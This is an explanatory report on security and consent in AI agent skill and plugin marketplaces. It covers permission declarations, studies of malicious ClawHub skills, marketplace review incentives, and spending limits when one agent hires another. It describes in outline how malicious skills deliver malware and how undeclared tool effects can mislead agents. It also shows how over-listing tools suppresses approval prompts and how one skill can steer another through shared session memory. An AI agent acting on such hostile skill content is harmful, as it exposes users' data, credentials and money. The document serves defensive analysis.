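Refusing new permissions is easier in Microsoft Teams than in Chrome, where a user who refuses an extension's new permission loses the extension. Microsoft's *Role of an admin to upgrade Teams apps to a newer version* explains that Teams users keep the old version of an app, without the new features, until they consent to the update's new permissions. An administrator cannot consent for them or force the update.

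Agent marketplaces should apply the Teams rule to skills, because a skill is a set of files and the old files can stay in place. The rule is harder to apply to a tool on the seller's server, since the seller may have replaced the old version for everyone. In that case, the agent's software should at least block any new tool until whoever approved the original installation approves it.

### Descriptions nobody has checked

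All these vetoes depend on knowing what a product does. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent learns about a tool from a name and description written by the tool's provider. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* notes that no central authority checks whether these fully describe the tool's effects. For example, a tool called "tidy calendar" might also delete appointments, and the protocol would not reveal this.

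A marketplace can do some checking itself. OpenAI makes sellers label each tool to show whether it only reads information, can do something irreversible, or reaches the public internet. A label that does not match the tool's behaviour is a common reason for rejection. But this check protects only people who use OpenAI's directory, and only as long as the server behaves as it did during the review.

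Skills have a weaker system of declarations. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read every file in each skill they took from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, and then ran nearly all of the skills in an isolated environment. Seven in ten skills contained evidence of at least one sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network. About 13% could reach passwords or other credentials.

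Authors may list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers did so. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, and 22% matched the skill's contents. The standard list has no entry for access to credentials, which a buyer would particularly want to know about.

Unlike a phone's permissions, the list also doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, it turns off the approval prompts for the tools it names. Listing tools the skill doesn't need, as 304 of the 770 did, therefore removes prompts for those tools. If the author leaves a tool out, the buyer is misled, but the user still gets a prompt when the agent tries to use it.

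Three of the five researchers work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it. The figures also describe what a skill could do. About half the skills showed evidence of being able to run commands, but only about one in twelve ran any when tested. Even if the scanner exaggerates, a declaration is a poor basis for consent when most authors skip it and nobody checks it.

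### Making declared permissions binding

Pirch and colleagues propose a permission system closer to the one on phones. Each skill would declare the permissions it needs, such as reading files, using the network or sending messages. The agent would ask the user to approve them, and its software would then check every tool call against the approved permissions. A weather skill could fetch a forecast but not open private email, regardless of its instructions.

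Enforcement would give skill authors a reason to declare permissions accurately. A skill wouldn't work if its author left out a permission it needed, and an author who asked for too many would have to explain why, for example, a weather skill needs the user's email. The marketplace would no longer have to trust the description, because the software would block any access the skill hadn't declared.

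Approval fatigue would remain, as Pirch and colleagues acknowledge, but a company can reduce it by having an administrator approve each skill once. Ordinary users would need short lists of permissions, each specific enough for them to notice when it doesn't fit the job.

Working out which skill caused an action is harder, because the model reads each skill along with everything else in the session before deciding which tools to call. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, trusted and untrusted material shared the same working memory. A weather skill without permission to send email could therefore influence one that has that permission. Permissions for each skill would hold only if the software also kept the skills' work separate, for instance by running each skill in a fresh session with only the data it needs. Until then, limiting what the whole session can reach is safer.

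Pandey and colleagues suggest that the marketplace or an independent assessor, rather than the skill's author, write the list of permissions based on the skill's files and tie it to the exact version examined. They have not built such a system. They also suggest prioritising dangerous combinations, such as access to both credentials and the network. In their sample, 397 skills could reach both, few enough to read by hand.

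### How many listings are harmful

Most of the evidence comes from 2026, because OpenClaw appeared only in November 2025. On 1 February, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Koi linked 335 of these to a single campaign. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one account published more than 300 harmful skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a higher Cisco estimate of over 800 malicious skills, roughly a fifth of the marketplace.

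ClawHub responded that month by having the malware service VirusTotal scan every skill. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub approves harmless skills automatically, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans active skills every day. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* adds that users can report skills for undeclared permissions, and that ClawHub can hide listings and ban accounts.

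In June, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found five malicious skills on ClawHub that had passed the scans, according to TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*. ClawHub removed all five and banned the accounts, but banned sellers can come back. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and found the same ones reappearing under new names or authors. Requiring verified identities, as OpenAI does, would make this harder.

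Other marketplaces appear to have a much smaller share of malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* reports a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two registries, or 0.16%. On one of them, skills.rest, 21 of 25,187 skills were confirmed malicious, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). Those registries mostly index skills from public repositories, whereas the attackers had uploaded theirs directly to ClawHub. The researchers also ran only the skills that looked suspicious, and counted only those whose harmful behaviour they confirmed.

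In July and August, Pandey and colleagues judged 5.4% of their sample malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat offered hacking tools, which security professionals also use. On a slightly broader measure, ClawHub's rate was 3.6%. This is not comparable with the earlier 12%, because the sample left out both the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used, so the drop does not show that the new scans reduced the rate.

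Pandey and colleagues found 1,306 skills that seemed honest but had high or critical exposure, meaning that a mistake or an attack could do a lot of damage through them. That is about four times the number of flagged skills at the same exposure levels, so a marketplace that looked only for malice would miss the larger group. Few of these skills should be banned, but buyers should know what each one can reach.

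### The marketplace as approver

The marketplace operator has a strong claim to refuse listings because it can examine each one once on behalf of every buyer. It can notice that one account has published 300 similar skills, which no single buyer would see. It can also act for all buyers at once, though the effect depends on the product. OpenAI can withdraw a plugin from its directory. When ClawHub removes a skill, new users cannot install it, but existing users keep its files, so the marketplace should also warn them.

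A marketplace has mixed incentives when it reviews listings. If it takes a commission, it loses money on every product it refuses. Free skills earn no commission, but they enlarge the catalogue, which attracts users. Strict review also drives sellers away, as the complaints to OpenAI suggest, while the harm from a bad listing falls mostly on buyers. A scandal can quickly change these incentives. ClawHub introduced its scans only after researchers found hundreds of malicious skills.

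A marketplace's operator may also compete with its sellers. Microsoft sells its own apps in the Teams store, and its *Grant and manage consent to Teams app permissions* says the option to view and consent to an app's permissions covers outside and custom apps but not Microsoft's. ClawHub similarly exempts official publishers. Both companies may have good reasons to trust their own products, but a customer deciding what an agent may read needs the same information whoever made the agent.

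OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice. It also chooses which plugins to promote, and sellers cannot request promotion. A seller whose plugin competes with a ChatGPT feature has to appeal to OpenAI itself. A marketplace operator should be able to remove a plugin in an emergency without waiting for a hearing, but it should give reasons soon afterwards. Someone outside the company should hear appeals from its competitors.

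A marketplace should be able to keep a product out of its own store, but its approval should never count as the buyer's. Its reviewer can establish that an invoice skill reads invoices and sends email, but only the company buying the skill knows whether its invoices contain patients' names. For the most powerful products, the marketplace could also require a certificate from an outside body, which would make it less tempted to go easy on a popular seller.

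### When one agent hires another

Marketplaces check listings before anyone knows what job an agent will get, so these checks cannot determine how much authority one agent may pass to another. ClawHub checks each skill at installation, but all installed skills can then use the same session's access. In test runs by Pandey and colleagues, agents invoked another skill while running 1,479 of the listings. In OpenAI's directory, a seller's server could pass work to a second agent without changing the tool's description, so OpenAI and the user might not find out. In Microsoft's stores, the administrator can refuse each agent's permissions at deployment, but that does not determine what two approved agents may do together. For now, the buyer's best protection is the limit on their own agent.

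Suppose someone gives an agent $200 to organise a colleague's leaving party. The agent spends $50 on a gift, then hires a second agent through a marketplace to book a room. The booking agent asks for authority to spend $500.

most the first agent can pass on = limit − money spent − money promised to others

The first agent can offer up to $150 ($200 − $50 − $0) or refuse. If it could offer $500, the buyer's limit would have no effect, because any agent that ran out of money could hire another with a larger budget.

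Only the buyer, or the budget holder if an employer is paying, can approve more spending, because it is their money. The marketplace and the sellers of the two agents have no right to raise the limit, and the sellers may profit if it is raised. With $50 already spent, a $500 booking would bring the total to $550, or $350 over the $200 limit. The buyer should see that total and approve one room on one date, because raising the first agent's limit to $550 would let it spend the extra money on something else if the booking fell through.

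The booking agent's operator could still pay for the room with its own money and charge the buyer the agreed price. The operator would then bear the risk of overspending. The first agent should tell the booking agent about the $150 limit at the start, so that the booking agent's operator cannot later say it reasonably believed the buyer had agreed to more.

Software can enforce these limits. The permission system in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* sits between an agent and its tools and applies the strictest rule that matches. If the buyer had to be asked about any payment over the remaining $150, and the employer banned paying more than $400 for a room, the software would send a $300 request to the buyer. It would refuse the $500 request without asking the buyer, and only the employer could change that rule.

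The same principle protects the booking agent's other customers. The booking agent may be able to see everyone's reservations, but hiring it should not give the party organiser's agent access to them. Under the overlap rule, the booking agent should use only the access that both the buyer and the venue allow for this job.

Longer chains make it harder for the buyer to understand what they are approving. If the first agent passes on its whole $150 and the booking agent hires a caterer's agent that requests $180, no agent in the chain has enough to give. The request has to go back to the buyer, who has never heard of the caterer. The buyer's software should write the approval prompt, because the sellers want the buyer to say yes. The prompt should name the caterer, the price and the new total. If the buyer doesn't answer, the caterer's agent gets nothing, and the other agents can look for a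 cheaper caterer.
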